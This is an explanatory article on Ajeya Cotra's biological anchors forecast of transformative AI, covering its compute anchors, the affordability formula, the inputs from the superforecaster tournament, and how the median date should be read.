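# What the biological anchors forecast estimates: when compute suffices, an upper bound, or when transformative AI arrives

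## What is the biological anchors framework, and what did it forecast?

The biological anchors framework is a method for forecasting when transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) might arrive. TAI is, roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train TAI, using the human brain and its evolution as points of comparison. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation. Her median estimate was about 2050.

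Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. Her report, commonly called the Biological anchors report, was a draft, but it became a standard reference. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites a survey of whom people defer to on the timing of TAI. Respondents mentioned only their own "inside view" more often than Cotra's report.

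### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a date

Cotra told Filan (2021), in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that what mattered most for Open Philanthropy's spending decision was whether one could plausibly argue that transformative AI (TAI) had a probability in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. Holden Karnofsky, one of the organisation's leaders, had argued in 2016 that the chance of TAI by 2036 was at least 10%, and Open Philanthropy was already working on that assumption.

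If the case held up, more money would go to reducing AI risk, and grants could be more specific because funders would have a fair chance of knowing which institutions would build TAI and what kinds of models they would use. If TAI within 30 years was implausible, slower investments would look better. Cotra's examples were working with high-school students and teaching careful reasoning broadly, aimed at a generation whose children might be the relevant researchers.

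The funder cared most about the early tail of the forecast, the probability that TAI would come soon, as Cotra told Filan. She added that she was most confident in the median, which is also the number most widely repeated.

In the post announcing the draft, Ajeya Cotra described the estimates as "very much in flux", said the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked readers not to share key graphics on social media.

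### What the report puts a price on

Cotra's test for TAI is economic growth. The world economy doubles about every 25 years, and TAI would make it grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years. Annual growth would rise from about 3% to about 30%. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives her threshold as 20–30% a year.

Transformative AI differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a program that can do everything a human can do, as well as a human can. A collection of specialised programs might pass the growth test without any of them being an AGI. Cotra wanted a definition that left open whether a system is an AGI or has feelings, because Open Philanthropy was concerned with the size of the upheaval.

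Nobody can estimate the compute needed to train "whatever makes growth ten times faster", so Cotra made the estimate for something narrower. She called it a transformative model, meaning a single trained model that would bring about TAI if many copies of it worked throughout the economy. She pictured something like a virtual human, able to do any job a person can do remotely, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She thought this would be enough to make growth ten times faster, and perhaps slightly more than necessary. The transformative model is a stand-in, and she did not claim that TAI would have to take this form. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a long review of the report, she thought TAI might be more likely to emerge from many interacting systems, as the Industrial Revolution did from many interacting technologies.

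The price here is the price of training. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky explains training with photographs of cats and dogs. A neural network starts in a random state, guesses which animal is in a labelled picture, and adjusts its internal connections after each guess. After a million pictures or so, it can tell the two apart. Each guess and adjustment takes arithmetic, which is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a machine or a brain. AlphaStar, the program that DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP and roughly $1 million to train, and Cotra treated it as the most computation-heavy training run of 2019.

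Cotra traced the idea of forecasting AI from the brain to the 1990s and to figures such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. Forecasters in that tradition estimated the brain's computing power, projected how fast the price of computation would fall, and expected AGI once hardware as powerful as a brain cost $1,000 or $10,000. This tended to put AGI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this was too early, because hardware that powerful is of little use without the right program to run on it. She therefore added the computation needed to find that program, which in machine learning means training it.

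### The six anchors

The central quantity in the report is the 2020 training requirement, the number of FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Nobody could measure this, so Cotra found six plausible ways to estimate the number from biology, which are called the anchors.

Nearly all of the anchors depend on an estimate of the brain's speed by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second. If each firing counts as 1 to 10 FLOP, the brain runs at around 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, 10^16 FLOP/s, because human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. A camera, for example, resolves less detail than an eye and takes more resources to make.

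Two anchors are based on computation biology has already done. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs between birth and age 32, which is 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, largely because AI systems need far more experience than people do to learn a comparable skill. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons appeared.

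For the remaining four, Cotra started from a model of roughly brain size and asked how much training it would need:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much material as a person would in one second. The number of data points rises with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. This is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, and about ten minutes for one that learns only from winning or losing a game of StarCraft.

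Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and she divided the neural network anchor into three versions with different horizon lengths. A typical data point is about 30 seconds long in the short-horizon anchor, about nine hours in the medium-horizon anchor, and about a year in the long-horizon anchor. The genome anchor also has data points of a year or more, but its model has about 750 million parameters, matching the number of bytes in the human genome, compared with some 300 trillion for the neural network anchors.

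Cotra gave these central figures, with a weight for how likely she thought each anchor was to be the right guide:

| Anchor | Median 2020 training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
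| None: the requirement is higher still | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10^28 FLOP rather than 10^27 because Cotra ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and assigned less probability to values from there up to 10^27. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already.

Secondary accounts do not always match this table. Cotra's figure for the evolution anchor is 10^41, but some accounts give 10^45. She multiplied 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^21 creatures alive at any time and by 10^4 FLOP/s per creature, roughly the computing power of a nematode worm's nervous system. Ahuja and Schmidt trace 10^45 to a later critique by Ege Erdil, who started from the energy the Earth receives from the sun and converted it into computation at the theoretical limit of efficiency. The neural network figures also differ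 between accounts, by up to a factor of 100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, swaps the weights of the short and long horizons in its 2022 guide to the report.

The last row of the table shows the 10% probability Cotra assigned to every anchor being too low. She said that she could see a case for 25% but not for 50%. She assumed that TAI would not arrive this century if every anchor was too low, so her probability of TAI by 2100 cannot exceed 90%, however cheap computation becomes.

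### From a requirement to a date

Cotra estimated, somewhat optimistically, that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. At that price, the computation required by the medium-horizon anchor would cost about $300 quadrillion, many times the world's wealth. It could become affordable only because hardware gets cheaper, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result, and the largest AI projects become willing to spend more. Cotra expected hardware and algorithms each to halve the cost about every two to three years. She compared the falling cost with the rising budget across the whole range of possible requirements to get a probability for each year.

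The result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The forecast is very wide. The requirement alone spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and Cotra told Filan she was uncertain "between 10 years and 80 years".

The median moves less than one might expect when the inputs change. Astral Codex Ten put different values into Cotra's spreadsheet, including a spending limit one-tenth as high, slower economic growth and more weight on the lifetime anchor, and the median moved from 2052 to about 2065. This is only modest evidence of robustness, because some of the changes pushed the date later and others pulled it earlier.

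Sources give several different years as the median. The model's output is 2052. Cotra rounded it to 2050, which Epoch AI attributes to a wish to avoid suggesting too much precision. The rounding changes little, since the curve stands at about 47% in 2050. Karnofsky gives about 50% by 2055, apparently because he was working in five-year steps. Some people quote 2053, which is neither the computed nor the rounded figure. They could have got it by reading the year off a plotted curve, or by taking "by 2052" to mean the end of that year. The forecast is so wide that none of these differences matters.

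The important disagreement is over what is supposed to happen in that year. On the most literal reading, the median is the first year in which the best-funded project could and would pay for the computation to train a transformative model. The report's question, as Epoch AI reproduces it, is when that computation might "become attainable for an AI development project".

Other readers take the median as a soft upper bound, because training one enormous model is a brute-force way to develop TAI and somebody may well find a way that needs less compute. They would be surprised if TAI had not arrived by the median date, but they don't rule it out. Epoch AI mentions this reading in passing, while Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, makes bounding the main reason to value the method.

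Most people probably read the median as a forecast of when TAI will arrive, with even odds that it exists by about 2050. Cotra gave them some reason to do so when she told Filan that she used affordability as a proxy for when TAI would occur, with reasons to expect it either before or after that point. Karnofsky had also written in his earlier summary that readers could roughly treat the curve as the probability that TAI has been developed by a given year.

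The 2052 date could be right on one reading and wrong on another. Suppose that somebody builds TAI in 2035 out of many specialised systems, at a small fraction of the cost of Cotra's single model. 2052 could still be correct as the date when the single model becomes affordable, and it would have held as an upper bound. It would have been 17 years too late as a forecast of arrival, although 2035 is well within the range that Cotra thought possible.

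## What event does the model's probability curve date?

The curve dates the purchase of the training computation, which is also the most literal reading of the median. Each point is the probability that some project could and would pay for the training by that year, if prices, algorithms and spending follow their expected trends. Cotra explained this in the last part of her report. She wrote that the model estimated whether the computation would be attainable for some project on a "business-as-usual" trajectory, and was "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI". Karnofsky quotes the passage in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, his answer to a critique by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Cotra also titled the spreadsheet behind the curve *When required computation may be affordable*.

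The distinction is easy to lose when people pass the numbers on. Epoch AI's guide states the question correctly, but the table of results has headings such as "P(TAI before 2030)" above figures that are the spreadsheet's probabilities that enough compute will be affordable by then.

### The affordability condition

The computation is affordable in year Y if this condition holds:

(2020 training requirement) ÷ (algorithmic progress by Y) ≤ (dollars spent on the largest run in Y) × (FLOP per dollar in Y)

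The left side is the computation training would require in year Y. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which better methods have cut the requirement since 2020. For example, if the requirement has halved twice, the factor is four. The right side is the computation the best-funded project would buy for a single training run.

It helps to move algorithmic progress to the other side. Multiplying all three trends together gives the largest 2020 requirement that somebody could meet in year Y:

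(largest 2020 requirement within reach in Y) = (algorithmic progress by Y) × (dollars spent in Y) × (FLOP per dollar in Y)

This threshold rises every year. The affordability date is the year in which it passes the true requirement, whatever that turns out to be.

### A worked example

Cotra started the forecast in 2025. She assumed that a dollar would then buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP and that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until a dollar bought 10^24 FLOP. Spending on the largest run would double about every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, which would grow by 3% a year.

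The example below adds a halving of the requirement every three years from 2020, to represent better algorithms.

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 6.4 × 10^18 |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $5.7 billion | $32 billion |
| FLOP bought | 4 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
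| Largest 2020 requirement within reach | 1.3 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^28 | 6.6 × 10^30 |

Between 2025 and 2035, the price of computation halves four times, so a dollar buys 16 times as much. Spending on the largest run doubles five times, to $32 billion, which is still only about a tenth of the GDP ceiling. In 2035, that budget buys about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. After fifteen years of algorithmic progress, a run of that size achieves what would have taken 32 times as much computation in 2020. If a transformative model would have taken 6.6 × 10^30 FLOP with the methods of 2020, its affordability date is 2035.

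Sources disagree about how quickly spending doubles. Epoch AI uses two years, while Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists 2.5 years as Cotra's figure. Cotra estimated that spending would grow from $1 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2040, which means doubling every 2.3 years, so both figures could be roundings of the same estimate. The choice matters little here, because with the slower doubling the largest run in 2035 costs $16 billion and the same requirement becomes affordable less than a year later.

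The hand calculation is also somewhat generous. The table keeps every rate constant, whereas in the spreadsheet each trend slows as it nears its ceiling. The spreadsheet also counts algorithmic halvings from 2025, with a separate entry for any earlier change in the requirement. With that entry at zero, the threshold for 2035 is about 2 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 6.6 × 10^30.

### How an uncertain requirement becomes a curve

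If somebody knew the 2020 training requirement exactly, the model would give a single year and there would be no curve. Cotra had a very wide distribution instead. For each year, she therefore took the share of the distribution that lay below that year's threshold, and that share is the probability on the curve. Since she expected algorithms to improve at different rates under different anchors, the calculation runs separately for each anchor and then adds up the results:

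(probability for Y) = sum over the anchors of (weight) × (share of that anchor's distribution within reach in Y)

In the example, the threshold for 2030 is above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP. The curve is still only at 8% in 2030 because that anchor has a weight of just 5%. By 2035 the threshold has nearly reached the short-horizon anchor's median of 10^31 FLOP, and that anchor has a weight of 20%.

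The same reasoning roughly explains the overall median. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors have a combined weight of 35%, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's weight adds another 15%. The curve therefore reaches 50% at about the time when a project could pay for a typical medium-horizon requirement. This is approximate because the distributions overlap, but it means the date near 2050 depends heavily on the guess that a transformative model learns from data points about nine hours long.

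An error in the compute requirement shifts the date when that compute becomes affordable, and the shift is larger for later dates. While all three trends continue at their full rates, a tenfold increase in the requirement delays affordability by less than three years. By the mid-2040s, at the rates in the example, spending has reached the GDP ceiling and algorithms have used up most of the improvement that Cotra allowed for the anchors that require less compute. Nearly all further progress then has to come from cheaper hardware, and another factor of ten takes seven or eight years. This is one reason the curve climbs so slowly in the second half of the century.

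Cotra used a probability distribution only for the amount of computation that training requires. For prices, spending and algorithmic progress, she used a single path each. The spread of the curve therefore reflects her uncertainty about the training requirement, but not the chance that hardware stops improving or investors lose interest. She dealt with that separately by publishing conservative and aggressive versions of the spreadsheet alongside her best guess. The medians she considered plausible ranged from 2040 to 2080.

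### What "2020 methods" means

Cotra's report estimates what training the model would require with the machine-learning methods of 2020, then lowers that requirement for every later year. The year 2020 fixes a unit, as it does when economists quote prices in 2020 dollars, so Cotra was not predicting that somebody would train the model in 2050 with 2020 algorithms.

How fast it falls, and how far, depends on the anchor:

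| Anchor | Time for the requirement to halve | Most it can fall by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Short-horizon neural network | 3 years | 100 times |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2 years | 1,000 times |
| Long-horizon neural network | 2 years | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000 times |

Cotra gave the anchors with lower compute requirements less room to improve because a low requirement would mean that the methods of 2020 were already fairly efficient. The three-year halving in the worked example is her rate for the short-horizon anchor.

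Her main evidence, which Hadshar quotes, was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown retrained leading image classifiers released from 2012 to 2019, stopping each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The 2019 classifier needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had used, which means the computation required halved every 16 months.

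Cotra chose slower rates than this. Image classification is a narrow problem with a well-defined score, and many researchers were trying to improve that score directly. Nobody can do the same for a transformative model, because nobody has trained one, so any savings have to come indirectly from work on other systems. They may also have to come from several areas at once, such as vision, language and motor control. The argument for a slower rate seems sound, but it doesn't establish how much slower, and Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model.

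She also made some allowance for breakthroughs. She had the 10% probability that the requirement lies above every anchor shrink to 3% by 2100, because a new idea might make a problem feasible that would otherwise take far too much compute. This raises the highest probability the curve could reach by 2100 from 90% to 97%.

### What "affordable" means

Cotra treats a training run as affordable only if the best-funded project would actually spend what it costs. A company with $100 billion in the bank that doesn't intend to spend more than $1 billion on a training run counts as a $1 billion project.

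The forecast therefore includes assumptions about what AI companies will want to do. For 2025, Cotra thought that excitement about deep learning would support training runs costing a few hundred million dollars even if they brought in little revenue, and that $1 billion was consistent with how fast budgets were growing. For 2040, she considered how much money a company could raise. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and had market values of around $1 trillion. She guessed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project of this importance, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion.

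Salaries, data, training environments and smaller experiments could bring the cost of the whole project to between two and ten times that of the final training run, so Cotra settled on about $100 billion for the run itself in 2040. In the long term, she assumed that no one would spend more than 1% of the largest economy's GDP on a single run. She based this limit on two American megaprojects: the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP spread over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% of a year's GDP over its four peak years.

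These figures assume that a transformative model would be so valuable that companies would stretch their finances to get one. That is reasonable if a company knows the training requirement in advance, but in practice nobody does. A company spending $100 billion would be betting that the requirement was low enough for the run to succeed, and the condition does not account for that risk. A cautious board might wait for years after the forecast's affordability date, or approve the money only once smaller systems had made success look likely.

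Governments and companies might also decline to fund the run for reasons other than cost. Suppose that in 2045 several companies could each pay for it, but all hold back because they consider it dangerous. The computation would be affordable in the ordinary sense but not under Cotra's definition, which requires a willing buyer. Her spending trend, however, would still include the money as if it had been spent.

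### The same requirement with other people's inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute tested how much the date depends on these economic inputs. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose 169 participants included 89 experts on topics related to existential risk and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. Three of the questions overlapped with Cotra's inputs. They covered the lowest price of computing power, spending on the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training image classifiers.

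Hadshar and the Institute converted the superforecasters' answers into the form the spreadsheet needed. Between 31 and 32 superforecasters had answered each question. Their figures replaced Cotra's for prices, spending and algorithmic progress, but her distribution of 2020 training requirements was left unchanged.

| | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' median inputs |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^17 |
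| Time for the price to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Probability of affordability by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| Probability of affordability by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Probability of affordability by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
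| Median | about 2050 | about 2090 |

The median moved about 40 years later, although the assumptions about what AI needs had not changed. The superforecasters were even more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but less optimistic about prices and, above all, budgets, which delayed the date. With their inputs, the largest training run in 2035 costs about $80 million and uses roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the largest run in 2025 with Cotra's inputs.

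The growth rates matter much more than the starting points. If the superforecasters had started with a $35 million run but accepted Cotra's growth rates, the lower budget would have delayed the forecast by only about four years. Hadshar identifies the slower doubling of spending as the largest cause of the difference. When the Institute set every input to the superforecasters' most aggressive plausible value, the median was about 2065. With the most conservative values, it was beyond 2100.

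There is good reason not to treat 2090 as a rival forecast, because the tournament's questions did not quite match the model's inputs. The tournament asked for the retail price of chips, while Cotra had in mind large companies that get discounts. It also asked about efficiency in image classification, a narrow kind of progress that Cotra had adjusted downward. The Institute checked this last point by lengthening the algorithmic halving time by a factor of 1.7, and the results hardly changed.

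The superforecasters did not necessarily accept the model either. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of TAI by 2070, defined as world output growing more than 15% in a single year, was 3.75%. Their inputs to the model give a 35% probability that the computation will be affordable by then. Some of that gap may come from the difference between affording the training and having TAI, but that doesn't fully explain it, since many of them would probably have rejected Cotra's training requirements too.

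The forecast's inputs can now be checked against later evidence. Hadshar noted that estimates available in 2023 already exceeded the superforecasters' figure for the largest training run by the end of 2024. Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 was then still more than ten times the cost of the most expensive known run. In 2022 she had raised her estimate of the compute a dollar would buy in 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Her original figure relied on an ageing chip and on public rental prices, when large companies paid two to three times less, and assumed that developers used only a third of a chip's capacity. At the rates in the worked example, that almost tenfold correction brings the date of affordability forward by less than three years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that most current forecasts of AGI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, well before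 the Institute's 2090.

### What the formula leaves out

The affordability condition has four terms, and all of them concern computation or the money to buy it. A project would need several other things before it had a transformative model:

- enough suitable training data, and environments in which the model could practise long tasks;
- researchers who knew how to set up the training and could solve the problems that came up along the way;
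- testing to establish that the finished model was reliable;
- permission from regulators, where the law required it.

The budget includes some money for data and staff, because Cotra allowed for project costs beyond the final run, but the model adds no time for obtaining them. If a company could pay for the computation in 2040 but still needed years to collect the data, the curve would still give 2040.

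The model also omits the time that training takes. Filan raised this with Cotra, using the example of a training run that needs around 10^30 FLOP on a computer that performs 10^20 FLOP/s, which would take more than 300 years. A project could shorten this by using many more chips, but only if parts of the training can run at the same time. Cotra thought they often could, since developers can feed a model 100,000 examples at once and get through 100 million in a thousand steps. She was much less sure about the evolution anchor and the longest horizons, where each example is a long sequence of actions. She conceded that a fuller model might stretch out the late end of the curve.

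All these omissions make the affordability date too early as a date for TAI. Other routes to TAI could make it too late, because the condition covers only the cost of the single large model, and a cheaper route might succeed first. Cotra told Filan that the uncertainty from outside the model was considerable, though probably smaller than the uncertainty within it. She used her own judgement to adjust for this outside uncertainty.

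## How did the report's author get from affordability to arrival?

Cotra moved from affordability to arrival mostly by judgement, but she wrote down what she was weighing in the fourth part of her report, *Timelines estimates and responses to objections*. Karnofsky quotes the main passages at length in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Cotra saw reasons why TAI might come before the affordability date and others why it might come after. She could not tell which were stronger overall, so she used nearly the same numbers for arrival as for affordability.

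### One route among many

Cotra estimated the cost of only one route to transformative AI, which was to train a single very large model using descendants of 2020 machine learning techniques. She called this the "big model path". Many different technologies might instead transform the economy together, or researchers might find an approach to AI that has little in common with today's machine learning.

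Cotra thought the median would still be useful in either case. By the time a project could afford to develop TAI by the big model path, somebody might plausibly have developed it by that path or a cheaper one. If there is a 30% chance that the big model path is affordable by a certain year, the chance that TAI exists by then should be at least 30%, because other routes can only add to it. She therefore wrote that her probabilities "should be underestimates".

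The argument works only if the big model path can produce TAI at all. Cotra thought it could because local search is feasible in theory. Local search improves a design by making many small changes and keeping those that help. Evolution produced the human brain this way, and the standard method of training neural networks is also a local search.

The argument also works only if, for every year, the curve gives the right probability that the whole path is feasible, but the curve covers only the computation. Cotra acknowledged this gap elsewhere in the report, writing that to be "maximally precise" she would have to lower the probability somewhat, in case datasets and training environments were not ready when the computation was.

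### Why she did not move the forecast earlier

Cotra thought there were other distortions too, many of which made the probabilities too high. After allowing for them, she found it unclear whether her numbers were too high or too low overall, so she did not treat them as underestimates.

Missing data and environments are one such distortion, and her assumption of business as usual is another. She did not try to model outside events that might halt AI research, such as strict regulation, so the probability of arrival by a given date has to be lowered to account for them.

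Karnofsky mentions that it is hard to turn mild surprise into a probability. If somebody would be mildly surprised to learn that a certain amount of computation was not enough for TAI, it is hard to say whether their probability that it is enough should be 60% or 80%. Karnofsky and Cotra both tended to choose more cautious numbers than the report alone would suggest, because they thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who expected TAI soon. Karnofsky said he did this more than Cotra.

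Cotra also interpreted her own anchors loosely. The 30% weight she gave the medium-horizon anchor, for example, covered a broad range of unknown methods of about the same difficulty, not just that anchor's exact recipe. This weakens the argument that other routes make her probabilities too low, because the weights already include some of those routes. Only methods that need much less compute than the anchor would make TAI more likely than she estimated.

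Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers disagreed with her and remained fairly confident that the probabilities were too low. They put more weight than she did on the anchors that need little computation, and found the argument about other routes more convincing.

Cotra decided to treat the numbers as "a rough central estimate for when TAI will be developed", neither particularly conservative nor aggressive. She admitted that she was combining many considerations in her head, and that a fully principled analysis would handle them separately.

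This makes the last step of the forecast much harder to check than the rest. Anyone can change the price of computation in the spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet has no entry for how long a project needs to collect its data or how likely a cheaper route is. Two people can accept the whole curve and still disagree by decades about arrival. When Karnofsky wrote his reply, his median for TAI was around 2060, while several people he knew had medians 15 years away or less, based on their interpretations of the same analysis.

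### Two curves that cross

Cotra thought the curve would be too high as a probability of TAI in the very short term and too low in the long term. For example, even if a project could pay for the computation by 2025, she thought it would have had only a few years to build datasets, test the model for robustness and satisfy regulators. By 2075, she thought somebody would probably have found an entirely different path to TAI.

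Both corrections fit into one equation, in which "affordable" refers to the computation for the big model path:

P(TAI by year Y) = P(affordable by Y) − P(affordable by Y, but no TAI yet) + P(TAI by Y, but not yet affordable)

The subtracted term covers worlds in which a project has the money but lacks something else it needs. The added term covers worlds in which somebody has already developed TAI more cheaply. Cotra did not put numbers on either term. The table below combines her curve with made-up corrections to show how they could work.

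| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation is affordable (Cotra's curve) | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Affordable, but no TAI yet (made up) | −4% | −10% | −2% |
| TAI, but not yet affordable (made up) | +1% | +10% | +8% |
| TAI has arrived | 5% | 46% | 84% |

In 2030, any project that could afford the training would have had little time to prepare for it, so the subtracted term is larger than the added one. By 2100, projects would have had decades to prepare and researchers would have had decades to find a cheaper method, so the added term is larger. The arrival curve therefore starts below the affordability curve and ends above it.

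The affordability curve therefore overestimates the probability of TAI in the early years and underestimates it in the late ones, so it cannot be an upper bound or a lower bound on that probability for the whole period.

Cotra did not say when the two curves cross, although the interpretation of 2052, her median for affordability, depends on it. If they cross before 2052, the chance of TAI by 2052 is above 50%, so the median for arrival is earlier and 2052 fits the description of a soft upper bound. If they cross after 2052, TAI is more likely than not to arrive later than that. Her phrase "rough central estimate" fits best with a crossing close to 2052. The midpoint of her two examples, 2025 and 2075, is also close to that date, but she probably picked those years only because they were clear cases.

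Open Philanthropy cared most about the chance of TAI within 10 to 20 years, and Cotra herself says the forecast's curve is most likely to be too high at the beginning of that period.

### Affordability as a proxy

Cotra explained the connection more simply in 2021, when she told Filan that affordability was a proxy for arrival. The proxy was useful because it was concrete enough for her to find a median. TAI might come sooner if developers combined several specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written code, before anyone could train a single transformative model. It might come later if the data or environments were not ready.

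She judged such errors to be smaller than the uncertainty already in the model, because her estimate of the training requirement alone spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

Converting years into computation supports her judgement. In the 2020s and 2030s, it takes a little under three years for ten times as much computation to become affordable, so a ten-year delay between affording the training and having TAI is equivalent to an error of between three and four orders of magnitude in the requirement. By the mid-2040s, the same tenfold increase takes seven or eight years, and a ten-year delay is equivalent to an error of little more than one order of magnitude. But this only compares the delay with the width of the forecast. A ten-year delay in every case would move the median from 2052 to 2062 while leaving the width unchanged.

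Cotra also told Filan that her personal distribution was somewhat wider than the model's, because the model might be wrong. The correction she had described in the report has the opposite effect. If the arrival curve starts lower and ends higher than the affordability curve, it is steeper, so arrival is less spread out than affordability. The two adjustments may partly cancel, which could help explain why her personal forecast ended up so close to the affordability curve.

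The curve already reflected some reasoning about arrival, because Cotra gave less weight to low training requirements given that nobody had built TAI yet. She told Filan that if so little compute were enough for TAI, she would also have expected companies to be selling more lucrative AI products already. If she had left out this reasoning and expected sudden progress, her forecast would probably have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten. The affordability date therefore depends partly on TAI not having arrived by 2020, as well as on estimates of brains, chips and budgets.

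Cotra also compared her results with forecasts that used other methods. A 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers, led by Katja Grace, had a median of about 2050 or 2060, as Cotra remembered it. One of Cotra's colleagues had estimated the chance of AGI from little more than how long people had been trying to build it and how many resources they had used. Another had extrapolated economic growth over thousands of years, which helped Cotra check whether growth as fast as her definition of TAI requires was plausible. She treated her colleagues' estimates as sanity checks on the survey and her own model, and said that large divergences would worry her.

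The survey is the most relevant comparison because its respondents estimated when advanced AI would arrive, not what it would cost to train. Its agreement with the curve gives some reason to use the curve to forecast arrival. That support is weak, though, because small changes in the wording of the questions had changed the answers a lot, as Cotra pointed out.

When Filan asked for the model's median date for when "we're going to get transformative AI", Cotra answered about 2050 and did not correct the question. A little later, she said she believed there was a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050. She expected this to mean impressive advances in several fields by 2030 and 2040.

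### Her forecasts after 2020

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that the results of the 2020 exercise had been roughly close to her all-things-considered probabilities of arrival at the time, which were based on everything she knew and not only on the model. She added that these probabilities had moved around a lot, depending on the day and on how someone asked the question.

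By 2022 she expected TAI sooner. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, reported the change in her median, and Cotra also gave new probabilities for several other years:

| | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability, 2020 model | 8% | about 20% | 46% | 2052 |
| Arrival, Cotra's view in 2020 | – | 15% | about 50% | about 2050 |
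| Arrival, Cotra's view in 2022 | 15% | 35% | 60% | 2040 |

The 2020 figures for 2036 make arrival slightly less likely than affordability, as her short-term correction predicts. The gap of five percentage points is too small to show much, since she was rounding and her views were shifting by more than that.

Cotra's probability that TAI would arrive by 2036 then rose from 15% to 35%, which tripled the odds, from 0.18 to 0.54. She took this to mean that what she had learned since 2020 was three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 than if it does not.

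The most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research and engineering. AI developers could use such a model to speed up their own field, and soon build models that could automate the rest of science. If human researchers would need ten years to get from the first kind of model to the second, a tenfold speed-up would reduce this to one year.

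One reader replied that computing power also limits the pace of AI research, particularly for the largest models, so replacing human labour might speed up research much less than this. The objection is serious because the shortcut from automated AI research to TAI depends on a large speed-up.

The lower bar also reduced the training requirement. A model that only has to do AI research can be smaller than one that has to do every remote job, and Cotra thought it could learn from shorter tasks. She had previously expected a transformative model to need practice at mastering new skills from scratch, with each attempt taking hours or longer. She now thought the first transformative models could be transformative without this ability. She put more weight on scaling up language models to about the size of a brain, with data points about one second long, compared with an average of 32 seconds in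 her original short-horizon anchor.

Several of her other reasons also concerned affordability. She corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar buys by almost a factor of ten. She also expected chips and algorithms to improve faster than the old trends suggested, because profitable AI products would attract more investment in them and AI systems would do some of the research.

Fast progress on some AI benchmarks was more direct evidence about when transformative AI would arrive. She wasn't sure how much weight to give it, because she had based her forecast on the brain and had no clear expectation of what models should be able to do by 2022.

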